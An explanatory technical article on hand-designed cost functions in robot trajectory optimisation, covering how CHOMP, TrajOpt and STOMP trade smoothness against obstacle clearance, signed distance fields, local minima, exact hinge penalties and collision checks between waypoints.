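# Hand-designed cost functions in robot trajectory optimisation

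## What a trajectory optimiser does

Trajectory optimisation is a way of planning a robot's movements. A program takes a rough path from the robot's present position to its goal, scores it with a formula called the cost function, and alters the path step by step to lower the score. In three well-known methods, CHOMP, TrajOpt and STOMP, people write the cost function by hand, and the robot's behaviour depends on what they put into it.

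*Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (Petrović, 2018) describes motion planning in general as converting a high-level task into a low-level description of how to move. If a robot arm must carry a cup of water from a shelf to a table, the task is "put the cup on the table", and the low-level description gives the motors an angle for every joint at every moment.

### Trajectories and their cost

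Many robot arms have seven joints, so seven angles specify the arm's posture. This list of angles is called a configuration, and the set of all possible configurations is the configuration space, which has one dimension for each joint. A trajectory is a sequence of configurations over time. A computer stores it as a list of configurations called waypoints, usually at equal time intervals. *STOMP* (Kalakrishnan, Chitta and colleagues, 2011) planned five-second motions for a seven-joint arm using 100 time steps, so the optimiser had roughly 700 numbers to adjust. The start and goal stay fixed. For the cup, these are the postures in which the hand grips it at the shelf and sets it down.

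Write q₀ for the start, q₁ to qₙ for the waypoints in between and qₙ₊₁ for the goal. The optimiser then looks for the waypoints that

minimise w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₖCₖ

where each C is one cost term added up over all the waypoints, and each w is a weight, the multiplier that sets how much that term counts against the others. One term might measure nearness to obstacles, another the tilt of the cup. A third usually measures smoothness. Schulman, Duan and colleagues, in *Motion planning with sequential convex optimization and convex collision checking* (2014), the journal paper on TrajOpt, use the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring waypoints. If one joint has to turn through 90 degrees, nine steps of 10 degrees cost 9 × 100 = 900, while a single jump costs 8,100. The squaring therefore favours movement in small, even steps, and since every extra turn adds to the sum, it also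 favours short paths.

With only two terms, a single weight is enough. In *Gaussian Process Motion Planning*, Mukadam, Yan and Boots add an obstacle cost to a smoothness cost multiplied by a number λ, and test the result on an arm that moves a milk bottle from a table to a cabinet shelf. Increasing λ favours a smoother path over clearance from obstacles. Schulman and colleagues planned paths for steering a flexible needle towards a target in the prostate. With a clearance weight of 1, the path ran close enough to nearby glands to be potentially unsafe, while a weight of 10 kept it further away. A larger clearance weight can also make the path longer.

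Designers may not want the optimiser to trade everything, however. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must satisfy, such as a limit on how far a joint can turn. A penalty is a cost term that grows as the trajectory violates a constraint, so the optimiser can trade the condition against other costs. "Keep the cup upright" can take either form. Schulman and colleagues list it among the constraints. Kalakrishnan and colleagues added the size of the violation to the cost, and afterwards counted a plan as successful only if the gripper stayed within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright and the arm hit nothing. The penalty usually worked but did not guarantee success, as 196 of 210 simulated runs passed.

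The difference between a cost term and a hard constraint is easy to blur in practice. MoveIt's *Using CHOMP Planner*, an undated guide to a widely used software package for robot arms, states that an obstacle weight of 0.0 makes CHOMP ignore obstacles and that 1.0 "would be a hard constraint". The second claim is imprecise, because under any finite weight a large enough reduction in the smoothness cost can still outweigh the cost of a collision.

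### Signed distance

To penalise closeness to the shelf, the optimiser has to measure it. A plain collision test returns only yes or no, so it gives the same result for a cup one millimetre inside the shelf board as for a cup ten centimetres inside. Most trajectory optimisers instead use the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle surface, counted as negative inside the obstacle. A point 4 cm clear of the board has a signed distance of +4 cm, and a point 2 cm deep in it has a signed distance of −2 cm. Inside an obstacle, the signed distance rises fastest in the direction of the nearest way out. This is useful because the first guess at a trajectory often runs straight through the furniture. In *CHOMP*, Ratliff, Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues (2009) describe the usable slope that the signed distance still provides during a collision as a key advantage.

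Ratliff and colleagues compute the distances in advance. They divide the workspace into small cubes, mark each as occupied or free, and calculate its distance to the nearest occupied cube and to the nearest free one. The first distance minus the second is the signed distance, and the table of these values is called a signed distance field. Computation time grows only in proportion to the number of cubes, and a 50 × 50 × 50 field took about 0.8 seconds on the computers of the time. Ratliff and colleagues approximate the robot by simple rounded shapes. For a sphere, the value at the centre minus the radius is a lower bound on the clearance of every point in it. Looking up a distance is fast, but if an obstacle moves, the program must recompute at least part of the field.

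TrajOpt, by Schulman and colleagues, needs no such table. It computes the signed distance between pairs of convex shapes, where one is part of the robot and the other is an obstacle or another part of the robot. If the shapes are apart, the signed distance is the length of the smallest shift that would bring them into contact. If they overlap, it is minus the length of the smallest shift that would separate them.

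Either kind of distance usually enters the cost together with a safety margin, the clearance below which the obstacle cost becomes positive. With a margin of 5 cm, the obstacle cost is zero for a cup 8 cm or 80 cm from the shelf, and positive for a cup 3 cm away. Researchers are still studying how to calculate these distances. *Analytic Conditions for Differentiable Collision Detection* (2025) treats signed distance as central to collision-free planning, and proposes an approximate version because the exact one takes a lot of computation and often has no well-defined slope.

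### Sampling planners and the three optimisers

The main alternative for arms with many joints is the sampling planner, which first looks for any path that avoids collisions. It draws random configurations, throws away those in which the robot hits something, and links the rest. A probabilistic roadmap links them into a network that can be reused for many later queries. A rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, grows branches from the start until one reaches the goal. The resulting path is often jerky and roundabout, so a further step repeatedly picks two configurations on it and tries to replace the stretch between them with a shorter one.

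Petrović explains that if a path exists, the probability that a sampling planner finds it approaches one as the running time grows, although the planner can never establish that there is no path. Some later variants also converge on the best path under a cost function. A trajectory optimiser isn't guaranteed to find a path, but it handles smoothness and clearance in the same calculation. *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization* (Schulman, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes two uses for it. It can smooth a path that another planner has found, or it can plan from scratch, starting from a trajectory that still contains collisions. For the cup, that starting trajectory is typically a straight line in configuration space, which turns every joint at a steady rate from its first angle to its last and may well pass the forearm through the shelf.

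CHOMP (Covariant Hamiltonian Optimization for Motion Planning) uses gradient descent to reduce the sum of a smoothness cost and an obstacle cost, and spreads each correction over the whole path to keep it smooth. TrajOpt solves a series of easier approximations to the original problem, increasing the penalty on violated constraints until the path satisfies them or the program stops without a solution. STOMP (Stochastic Trajectory Optimization for Motion Planning) tries random variations of the current path and combines them, giving more weight to those with lower costs, so it doesn't need gradients.

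All three still appear in current classifications of planners. *OPENSCVX* (Hayner, Norris and colleagues, 2026) sorts planners into search-based, sampling-based, learning-based and optimisation-based families, and adds that many modern systems combine several of them.

### Local minima and the first guess

Suppose a tall vase stands between the shelf and the table. The arm can carry the cup in front of the vase at a cost of 9, or behind it at a cost of 12. Every path halfway between the two runs through the vase and costs 40. An optimiser that starts behind the vase and accepts only small changes that lower the cost will settle at 12. This is a local minimum, a trajectory that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Some local minima are only inefficient, but others still contain a collision, because every small change that reduces the collision at one point makes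 something else worse.

The first guess largely decides which minimum the optimiser reaches, and a collision-free guess is not always the best one. Ratliff and colleagues ran CHOMP on 105 household problems for a robot arm and got collision-free paths for 99. They also found that starting from a straight line, despite its collisions, usually led to a lower final cost than starting from an RRT planner's path. Their explanation is that the RRT path takes no account of smoothness, so CHOMP begins in a bad region and quickly falls into a poor minimum there.

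MoveIt nevertheless recommends starting from a sampling planner's path when a bad initial guess traps CHOMP. This advice is about finding a path at all, so it does not conflict with the averages of Ratliff and colleagues, which measure the quality of finished paths and exclude the problems that CHOMP could not solve.

A simpler remedy is to start several times from different guesses and keep the best result. Schulman (2013), announcing the release of TrajOpt, wrote that it found collision-free paths reliably, "especially with multiple initializations", and reported 204 successes out of 204 on its own benchmark collection. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2013), in *CHOMP*, the longer journal version of the method, use randomness to help the search leave high-cost local minima. Ratliff and colleagues had tried the same idea in 2009, but on harder problems the search still got stuck within any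 practical time limit. Those results reflect the test problems and computers of the time, but the weakness remains. Hayner and colleagues write that numerical trajectory optimisers typically seek locally optimal solutions and that their performance can depend on the first guess.

### Planning while the robot moves

A robot that plans offline finishes its plan before it moves, while one that plans online replans during the motion because its surroundings may change. For example, if a person sets a jug down in the cup's path, the sensors detect it and the arm has a fraction of a second to find a new trajectory. The robot keeps sensing and replanning until the cup reaches the table.

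Each round has a time budget, which can be tight. In an early use of CHOMP, Ratliff and colleagues planned single footsteps for LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. A step lasted between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, and in the worst case the optimisation took about one and a half times as long, so the team computed the trajectories before the robot carried them out. A few years later, Schulman and colleagues reported planning times of 100 to 200 milliseconds for typical arm problems, which would allow at least five plans a second if nothing else took time.

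Another way to save time is to plan the distant future in less detail, since moving obstacles will probably invalidate that part of the plan anyway. Steffens (2013) modified STOMP for household robots so that waypoints are close together in the near future and further apart later on. The modified planner fills in the later part as it replans.

An online planner usually starts each round from its last plan, without the part the robot has already carried out. Most of that plan is still good, so a few corrections may be enough. However, small corrections can miss a much better route. If the last plan took a cup behind a vase and someone then clears a better path in front, the new plan will still go behind. If computing time runs out early, the arm has to follow the optimiser's latest path, which may not even be a local minimum.

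### Designed cost, intended cost and bias

A perfect search would remove all of these difficulties, but the designed cost could still differ from the intended cost. The designed cost is the function that people wrote and the optimiser minimises. The intended cost is the ranking of trajectories that the designers would endorse if they saw all the consequences. Nobody ever writes the intended cost down in full, and the best path under it may not be the best path under the designed cost.

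MoveIt warns its users that moving through a thin obstacle may cost less than taking a long, winding path that avoids every collision. Suppose a designed cost adds 1 for each centimetre of travel and 10 for each waypoint inside an obstacle, and a thin partition separates the shelf from the table. The direct route is 60 cm long and puts one waypoint inside the partition, so its cost is 70. The route around the partition is 90 cm long, so its cost is 90. The optimiser correctly returns the route through the partition, and a better optimiser would return it more reliably. Ratliff and colleagues encountered a milder form of this conflict in some of their arm problems, where the preference for smooth trajectories caused additional collisions. They lessened the problem by adding 0.001 to the diagonal of the matrix that defines smoothness.

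Leaving a term out of the cost function does the same damage as weighting it badly. *STOMP Motion Planner* (2010), an announcement from the Robot Operating System (ROS) project, called the planner's usefulness "limited only by the creativity of the system designer", since it can optimise any criterion that matters to the task. This was meant as praise, but relying on the designer to think of every criterion is also a risk. If no one includes a term for tilt, a path that turns the cup upside down scores as well as one that keeps it level.

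Here, bias means a systematic preference for some paths that nobody chose deliberately. A preference for wide clearance is not a bias if the designer asked for it. The smoothness term from the beginning of this section does contain a bias. It penalises a ten-degree turn equally at the shoulder and the wrist. With the arm stretched out to 80 cm, turning the shoulder ten degrees moves the cup about 14 cm, while turning the wrist ten degrees, with the cup 15 cm away, moves it less than 3 cm. A designer may have picked the formula because it is easy to minimise, without asking whether those two movements should have the same cost.

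## How CHOMP trades smoothness against obstacle clearance

In its simplest form, CHOMP's smoothness term also treats all joints alike. Its obstacle term, by contrast, depends on where each part of the arm is in the room, so a small turn of the shoulder that carries the hand into a shelf counts in full. Ratliff and colleagues add the two together:

U(ξ) = F_smooth(ξ) + F_obs(ξ)

Here ξ is the whole trajectory, with its waypoints stacked into one list of numbers. *Manipulation Trajectory Optimization with Online Grasp Synthesis and Selection*, a 2019 paper on planning a grasp and a motion together, still uses this objective, with an explicit weight between the two terms.

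### The smoothness term

For a single joint, F_smooth is half the sum of the squared steps between neighbouring waypoints, including the step from the fixed start and the step to the fixed goal. Multiplying out the squares gives what mathematicians call a quadratic form:

F_smooth(ξ) = ½ ξᵀAξ + bᵀξ + constant

With three waypoints between the start q₀ and the goal q₄, the matrix A has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2), and b is (−q₀, 0, −q₄). A couples neighbouring waypoints, while b and the constant contain the two end points. Without obstacles, the minimum-cost trajectory is a straight line with equally spaced waypoints.

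Designers can also penalise higher derivatives. Ratliff and colleagues allow a weighted sum of squared velocities, accelerations and so on, each of which adds a term to A. MoveIt has separate settings for velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). In every case, A does not depend on the obstacles and stays constant throughout the optimisation.

### The obstacle potential

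The obstacle term begins with a cost for a single point of the robot's body. If d is the point's signed distance and ε is the safety margin, the cost c has three pieces:

- c = 0 when d is greater than ε
- c = (d − ε)² / 2ε when d is between 0 and ε
- c = ε/2 − d when d is negative

For a margin of 20 cm, with distances in metres, this gives the following values.

| Position of the point | Signed distance | Cost | Steepness |
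|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm clear | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm clear | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| In contact | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 cm inside | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

Steepness is the rate at which the cost rises as the point moves towards or into the obstacle, and it determines how strongly the optimiser pushes the point away. It grows evenly from zero at the edge of the margin to its full value at contact. Ratliff and colleagues mention a simpler formula, the larger of ε − d and 0, whose steepness jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the margin. That formula would give a cost of 0.10 at 10 cm clearance, four times as much as the smooth version, so choosing the smooth curve also lowers the cost of moderate closeness.

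Once the point is inside the obstacle, the push stays constant at any depth. The cost also doesn't jump at the surface. A point 10 cm inside a cupboard door has only twice the cost of a point that just touches it.

### How the update spreads a correction

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient g, which lists the slope of the cost with respect to each number in the trajectory, and changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. An obstacle affects the cost only at nearby waypoints, so this method bends the path sharply there and leaves the other waypoints unchanged.

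Suppose one joint turns at a steady rate through nine waypoints between its start and goal, in ten steps, and only the middle waypoint is in collision. Moving that waypoint alone by 10 degrees changes two steps by 10 degrees each and adds 200 to the sum of squared steps. If the four waypoints on each side also move, by 8, 6, 4 and 2 degrees, all ten steps change by 2 degrees and the sum rises by only 40. On a path with 100 steps, the increases are 200 and 4, so the advantage of spreading the change over the whole path grows with the number of waypoints.

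CHOMP gets this kind of shift by redefining what counts as a small change. At each iteration it picks the change δ that minimises

gᵀδ + (η/2) δᵀAδ

The first part predicts how much the cost will fall, on the assumption that the slope stays the same. The second part charges for the roughness that the change itself would add, and the number η sets how heavily. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so g + ηAδ = 0, and therefore

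δ = −(1/η) A⁻¹g

CHOMP's update multiplies the gradient by A⁻¹, the inverse of the smoothness matrix. For nine waypoints, the middle column of A⁻¹ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, which has the same tent shape as the shift of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 degrees. Each column peaks at one waypoint and falls to zero at the fixed start and goal. A push on one waypoint therefore moves all of them, and the effects of several pushes add together. *Multigrid CHOMP with Local Smoothing* explains that this reduces the time changes take to travel down the trajectory.

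"Covariant" in CHOMP's name means that, in the limit of small steps and closely spaced waypoints, the change this rule makes depends on the path itself and not on the numbers a program uses to store it. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues call this invariance to reparametrisation. Ratliff and colleagues also argued that, close to a local minimum, CHOMP should converge faster than ordinary gradient descent by a factor proportional to the number of waypoints. Their argument assumes a region small enough for the obstacle cost to be convex (bowl-shaped), so it doesn't cover the early iterations in which the arm still passes through obstacles.

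The same algebra shows where the two terms come to rest. The gradient of F_smooth is Aξ + b, and multiplying it by A⁻¹ leaves the path's deviation from the straight line. Each update thus moves the path a fixed fraction of the way back to the straight line, and adds the tents that the obstacles produce. The movement stops when

ξ − ξ_line = −A⁻¹g_obs

where g_obs is the gradient of the obstacle term alone. If a designer doubles the weight on smoothness, the same push from the obstacle supports only half the detour.

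Outside the safety margin, obstacles exert no push on the path, so it returns to the straight line. If the straight line is blocked and CHOMP converges on a detour, at least one point of the robot must therefore still be inside the margin. A designer who sets a 20 cm margin gets less than 20 cm of clearance at the tightest place, and how much less depends on the weights.

CHOMP smooths corrections for joint limits with A⁻¹, as it does for obstacles, but joint limits are not part of the cost. When a joint exceeds its limit, CHOMP computes the correction that would bring the offending waypoints back to the limit, multiplies it by A⁻¹, and scales the result until the largest violation disappears. It repeats this if other violations remain, though Ratliff and colleagues never needed more than one pass in their experiments. The 2013 version of CHOMP can also enforce hard constraints along the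 trajectory.

### Why the obstacle cost includes speed

The cost c of single points must be combined into a cost for a whole movement. Adding up c over time lets a robot lower its total cost by moving faster. Suppose a zone 0.5 m wide has a constant cost of 0.1. A hand that crosses it at 0.5 m/s is inside for 1 second, which adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the total. At 5 m/s it is inside for 0.1 seconds, which adds 0.01, a tenth as much for the same path.

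Ratliff and colleagues therefore multiply the cost by the speed of the body point before adding it up:

F_obs = ∫∫ c(x) · ‖dx/dt‖ du dt

The inner sum runs over all points u of the robot's body, and x is each point's position in the room. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so the formula adds up cost per metre travelled. The hand's cost is now the same at 0.5 m/s (0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05) and at 5 m/s (0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.05). On a computer, the formula becomes the average cost at two neighbouring waypoints multiplied by the distance the point travels between them.

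The same loophole turned up later in a robot that learns by trial and error. In *N²M²* (2022), a mobile robot learns to drive its base while its arm follows a given motion, and it can also choose how fast the arm moves. The designers applied the penalties for collisions and unreachable postures per unit of distance instead of per time step, because the robot could otherwise have reduced them by rushing through difficult postures.

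The correction also means that a hand passing 5 cm from a vase at 2 m/s gets the same obstacle cost as one passing at 0.1 m/s. The smoothness term penalises speed equally everywhere, so nothing in the objective makes the arm slow down near the vase in particular. Ratliff and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the optimiser can't lower the obstacle cost just by changing the timing. It's also an omission if the robot may misjudge where the vase is, because a fast collision does more damage than a slow one. Nor can CHOMP compensate by slowing the whole movement, because the number of waypoints fixes the duration in advance.

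Other planners add the missing preference in different places. In *Nonholonomic Motion Planning as Efficient as Piano Mover's* (2023), which plans for vehicles that cannot move sideways, the maximum speed can depend on the distance to the nearest obstacle. Passing close to an obstacle then takes longer, so the planner does it only when necessary, for example to enter a parking space. *RoboPace* (2026) keeps the path unchanged and adjusts the timing in a separate step. Near each waypoint where contact matters, it gradually lowers the permitted joint speeds until no part of the hand exceeds a chosen contact speed. Away from contact, only the robot's velocity and acceleration limits restrict its speed. A designer could combine CHOMP with such a step, but would have to know that CHOMP's objective lacks this preference.

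Counting distance also changes the direction in which obstacles push. The gradient of F_obs has no push along the direction of travel, because moving a waypoint forwards or backwards along the path changes only the timing. It consists of a sideways push and a term that shortens the path in costly regions by straightening bends. A body point travelling at right angles into a flat wall therefore gets no sideways push from that wall, so another part of the robot has to provide one.

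Ratliff and colleagues measure the distance travelled in the room, whereas an earlier method by Sean Quinlan measured it in configuration space. They say that measuring it in the room works substantially better in practice. This makes sense for the cup, since a centimetre of travel past a shelf edge carries the same risk whichever joint produced it.

### The tests of 2009

The first experiments with CHOMP used a Barrett WAM arm, which has seven joints. Ratliff and colleagues planned for six of them, because the seventh only rotates the hand in place. They chose 15 postures in one household scene, such as reaching for an object on a table or into a cupboard. Planning a path between every pair of postures gave 105 problems, and CHOMP solved 99 of them. Each run lasted 400 iterations, or about 12 seconds on the computers of the time, and most of the improvement came within the first 100 iterations.

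With A replaced by the identity matrix, which turns the update into plain gradient descent, the optimiser could not pull the arm free of the obstacles. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that spreading the correction along the trajectory matters, because only the update changed and the cost function stayed the same.

The advantage of straight-line starts over paths from a sampling planner was smaller, averaging about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale that typically ran from 17 to 24. Ratliff and colleagues put this at roughly 3% of the range covered during optimisation, but that percentage may understate the advantage. If the logarithm is natural, a difference of 0.5 means a final cost about 40% lower.

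All 105 problems use the same scene and 15 postures, so they are far from independent, and a 94% success rate on them is weak evidence of performance in a different kitchen. Later comparisons with STOMP and TrajOpt used other problem sets. The 2009 results show that a local optimiser could handle everyday arm problems that people had usually given to sampling planners.

### Repairs made by hand

CHOMP needed several adjustments before it worked this well, and the largest was for thin obstacles, such as table tops. The nearest way out of a table top switches from up to down at its middle. If the robot's forearm passes right through, the signed distance pushes the part above the middle up and the part below it down, so the two pushes oppose each other.

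Passing through a thin obstacle can also have a low obstacle cost. If one point of the hand, with a 20 cm margin, goes straight through a shelf board 2 cm thick, the approach adds 0.0067 to the cost, the two centimetres inside the wood add 0.0021, and the departure adds another 0.0067, for a total of about 0.015. For this point, that is lower than the cost of travelling one metre alongside the board at a clearance of 10 cm, which is 0.025.

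Ratliff and colleagues dealt with the conflicting pushes by ignoring part of the arm. At each time step, the program works outwards from the base and drops all obstacle costs beyond the first collision. The base is always free of collisions, so the stretch of arm before the collision can pull the rest out the way it came. This worked well on their household obstacles. But because the cost leaves out later collisions, an arm with its elbow in a shelf and its hand in a wall has the same obstacle cost as an arm with only its elbow in the shelf. When the elbow comes free, the cost of the hand suddenly reappears.

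Ratliff, Toussaint and Schaal report in *Understanding the Geometry of Workspace Obstacles in Motion Optimization* that long thin obstacles and small poles still created badly behaved problems, with many poor local minima, for CHOMP, TrajOpt and STOMP. They asked whether such problems are inherently hard or only look hard because the optimiser measures distance as if the obstacle were not there. Their alternative changes how distance is measured around an obstacle so that the shortest path curves past it. In their demonstrations, it found strongly bent motions around thin obstacles in about half a second.

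The second repair, the 0.001 that Ratliff and colleagues added to the diagonal of A, makes corrections more local. With plain squared steps and a path of 100 steps, a push in the middle moves a waypoint 25 places away half as far as the middle one. Adding 0.001 reduces this to about 38%, so the path can bend around an obstacle while shifting its distant parts less.

MoveIt calls this number "ridge_factor" and gives 0.001 as an example value. People add it to help the arm avoid obstacles, but MoveIt's guide describes it as an addition to the cost matrix itself, where it also penalises the square of every joint's angle at every waypoint. This draws the arm towards the posture in which all the angles are zero. With unscaled steps, holding a joint at 1 radian for 100 waypoints would add 0.05 to the cost, ten times as much as turning it through a full radian in 100 even steps. Programs that scale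 their steps differently will get a different ratio, but the pull is still towards the zero posture.

The third repair was for LittleDog, a small walking robot. Whenever the swinging leg collided with the terrain, an extra cost penalised it for being below a height known to be clear. This pushed the colliding points upwards regardless of what the signed distance indicated. The rule works for a robot stepping over rocks, because moving up takes the leg out of the ground, but it would drive an arm reaching under a table into the table top. Ratliff and colleagues also added costs for postures in which the feet could not reach their footholds and for leaning too close to the edge of the supporting feet. With these terms, CHOMP almost always found a collision-free step, even when the first guess contained many collisions.

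The designers made each of these repairs by looking at bad trajectories, working out which part of the cost was responsible and changing it for the robot they had, rather than by deriving it mathematically. This kind of adjustment continues. MoveIt advises its users that CHOMP's default settings work well without obstacles, but that the planner will probably get stuck in local minima when there are many. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues proposed a randomised search to deal with such minima, but MoveIt lists that setting as unused. Ratliff and colleagues had already suggested training the cost on examples instead of adjusting it by hand.

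### Functional gradients after CHOMP

CHOMP's theory treats a trajectory as a continuous curve, but the program stores a list of waypoints and relies on A to make neighbouring waypoints move together. In *Functional Gradient Motion Planning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Marinho, Srinivasa and colleagues build the path from a few smooth bumps. A function called a kernel sets the shape of each bump, so changing the path at one moment always changes it at neighbouring moments too. CHOMP's waypoints are a special case in which A⁻¹ supplies the bump.

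Building a trajectory from smooth bumps instead of waypoints allows larger optimisation steps. In one example with a simple robot in a plane, five iterations were enough, compared with 28 smaller ones for waypoints. Marinho and colleagues also replaced the sum of the cost over distance with the cost at only the worst points, roughly one for each obstacle. The resulting paths scored only 5% higher on the old sum, but the new cost is almost the same for a hand that passes an obstacle once as for one that follows its surface for a metre.

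Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use a kernel in *Natural Functional Gradients for Smooth Trajectory Optimization*, but they do not compute the slope of the cost. Their program adds random smooth variations to the current path, typically 100 at a time, and runs each through a collision check or a physics simulator. It gives each variation a weight of exp(−N × cost) and moves the path by the weighted average. With N = 20, a variation with a cost of 0.1 counts about seven times as much as one with a cost of 0.2. The cost can therefore include jumps, such as at the moment of contact, where it has no usable slope.

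The kernel now replaces A⁻¹. Park and colleagues define it in seconds, and for a five-second arm movement they set its width to 2.5 seconds. Points on the trajectory half a second apart then move almost together, whether the program stores 50 waypoints or 500. In CHOMP, the effect of the smoothness term depends on the spacing of the waypoints unless the designer rescales the term.

Park and colleagues compared CHOMP with the new method on a robot arm that inserts a cylinder into a cabinet, using five random seeds for each setting. CHOMP succeeded every time in free space and with the cabinet fully open, but never with the opening a quarter or half closed. The new method succeeded in all four settings, taking 104 seconds on average for the quarter-closed cabinet and 166 seconds for the half-closed one. With the cabinet fully open, CHOMP took 0.3 seconds and the new method took 4.1, and CHOMP's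 average jerk was about a quarter as large.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. All the optimisers started from a single straight line, so CHOMP didn't get the restarts that people normally use when it gets stuck. A simulator also judged the results, and the new method had optimised against simulator contacts, while some of the other planners relied on their own approximations of the robot's shape. Still, CHOMP's zero successes in both narrow settings fit what Ratliff and colleagues found in 2009, when it got stuck in local minima on harder problems.

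Park and colleagues also prove that, for a large enough N, their averaged objective slopes towards the best trajectory from everywhere outside a small region around it. The proof assumes a single best trajectory and an exact average over all possible variations, whereas the program estimates that average from only 100 samples. The proof also does not give a sufficient value of N for a particular cabinet. People still write the cost by hand, in this case from penetration depth, contact information and path length. They also choose the kernel, and Park and colleagues report that its width and structure can affect performance.

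## How TrajOpt turns constraints into penalties

CHOMP's smoothness cost can partly override the safety margin. In TrajOpt, Schulman and colleagues instead make the margin a constraint that the finished path must satisfy, and they enforce it with penalties.

TrajOpt solves problems of the form

minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

where x contains all the waypoints. The objective f is the sum of the squared steps between neighbouring waypoints, plus any costs that the designer adds. The inequalities gᵢ can express joint limits, speed limits and clearance from obstacles. The equalities hⱼ can express that the hand must finish in a particular position, or that the cup must stay upright. For Atlas, a humanoid robot, Schulman and colleagues also required the centre of mass to stay above the supporting feet, with one inequality for each edge of the supporting area.

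### The hinge penalty

The collision constraint requires a signed distance of at least d_safe, the safety margin, between every link of the robot and every obstacle. TrajOpt replaces it with the penalty

max(d_safe − signed distance, 0)

The name "hinge" comes from the graph, which is flat outside the margin and then bends into a straight slope. With a margin of 5 cm, the penalty is 0 at a clearance of 8 cm, 2 at a clearance of 3 cm, and 6 when the link is 1 cm inside the obstacle. CHOMP's designers mentioned the same formula before choosing a smoother curve.

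The signed distance is a complicated function of the joint angles, so TrajOpt approximates it with a linear one. It finds the closest points on the link and the obstacle, assumes they remain the closest, and calculates how fast each joint would move the link's point away from the obstacle. Suppose the forearm is 2 cm from a shelf and its closest point is 17 cm from the elbow. Turning the elbow by one degree moves that point about 0.3 cm, so the approximate distance after θ degrees is 2 + 0.3θ, and a turn of 10 degrees restores the 5 cm margin.

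This approximation becomes less accurate as the arm turns, because the closest points change. It can also give the wrong slope when two flat faces meet, although Schulman and colleagues report that the optimiser did not seem to get stuck there.

TrajOpt measures the distance between whole shapes and searches for a single shift that frees the whole link. This avoids the opposing pushes that a table top can produce in CHOMP, though neighbouring links or waypoints can still pull in opposite directions.

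### Three nested loops

TrajOpt adds up all the constraint violations, multiplies the sum by a coefficient μ and adds the result to the objective. It then reduces this total using three nested loops.

The outer loop controls μ. If the path still violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance when the inner loops finish, the program multiplies μ by ten and runs them again from the current path. It stops when the path satisfies every constraint or when μ passes an upper limit.

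The middle loop builds a convex approximation of the problem around the current path, using straight-line estimates such as 2 + 0.3θ. The result is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers can find its global minimum quickly. The hinge has a kink, so it does not fit this form directly. TrajOpt therefore introduces an extra variable t for each hinge and requires t to be at least 0 and at least d_safe minus the estimated distance. Minimising the total pushes t down to the larger of the two, which is the hinge's value. Constraints that are already linear, such as joint limits, go into the quadratic program unchanged and need no penalty.

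In the inner loop, the solver may change each joint angle only within a small range, called the trust region, because the estimates are accurate only near the current path. The program then compares the predicted improvement with the real one. If the predicted fall was 10 and the real total fell by 8, the program accepts the step and enlarges the trust region. If the real total rose, perhaps because the far end of the forearm swung into a wall, it rejects the step, shrinks the region and solves the quadratic program again.

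This method is called sequential convex optimisation. Because each approximation is convex, the solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum within a single step, but it can still converge to one in the original problem.

### Why an absolute-value penalty can be exact

TrajOpt penalises constraint violations in proportion to their size. It uses the absolute value for equality constraints and, for inequality constraints, a hinge function that is zero when the constraint is satisfied. Squaring the violation is more common.

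Suppose a program must minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, so the correct answer is 1. With the hinge, it minimises

x² + μ · max(1 − x, 0)

Below 1, the slope of x² + μ max(0, 1 − x) is 2x − μ, so the minimum is at μ/2 when μ is less than 2. For any μ of 2 or more, the minimum is at exactly 1, because beyond 1 the penalty is zero and x² only rises. With the squared penalty, μ max(0, 1 − x)², the slope below 1 is 2x − 2μ(1 − x), so the minimum is at μ/(1 + μ), which is less than 1 for every finite μ.

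| Coefficient μ | Hinge penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

With the squared penalty, the minimum never reaches x = 1, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero as x approaches the constraint, while the slope of the objective x² approaches 2. The hinge penalty keeps its full slope μ right up to the constraint. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a large enough finite coefficient gives the penalised problem the same minimum as the constrained one.

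The threshold is 2 because x² has a slope of 2 at the constraint. If a designer doubles the objective to 2x², the threshold becomes 4. In a real planning problem nobody knows the threshold in advance, so TrajOpt raises μ in large steps. If μ starts at 1, a single tenfold increase takes it past both thresholds. Doubling the weight on smoothness therefore shortens a detour in CHOMP but need not do so in TrajOpt, because μ can rise further.

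An exact penalty does not guarantee a collision-free path. Suppose a link 10 cm thick is in a slot 4 cm wide between two deep walls. Moving it 1 cm to the left reduces its overlap with the right wall by 1 cm and increases its overlap with the left wall by the same amount. The total penalty does not change, so multiplying it by ten does not create a slope. Schulman and colleagues list simultaneous collisions with several obstacles as a typical reason an optimiser gets stuck in a path that still contains collisions.

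### Collisions between waypoints

A path can be free of collisions at every waypoint and still pass through an obstacle. Suppose a finger 4 cm thick moves 10 cm between two waypoints, and a shelf board 2 cm thick lies halfway. The finger is 2 cm clear of the board at both waypoints but passes through it in between.

TrajOpt checks the space that a link sweeps out between two consecutive waypoints. It computes the convex hull of the link's shapes at those waypoints, which is the smallest convex shape that contains both. The hinge penalty then applies to the signed distance between this hull and the obstacle. If a convex link moves without turning, the hull is exactly the volume it passes through.

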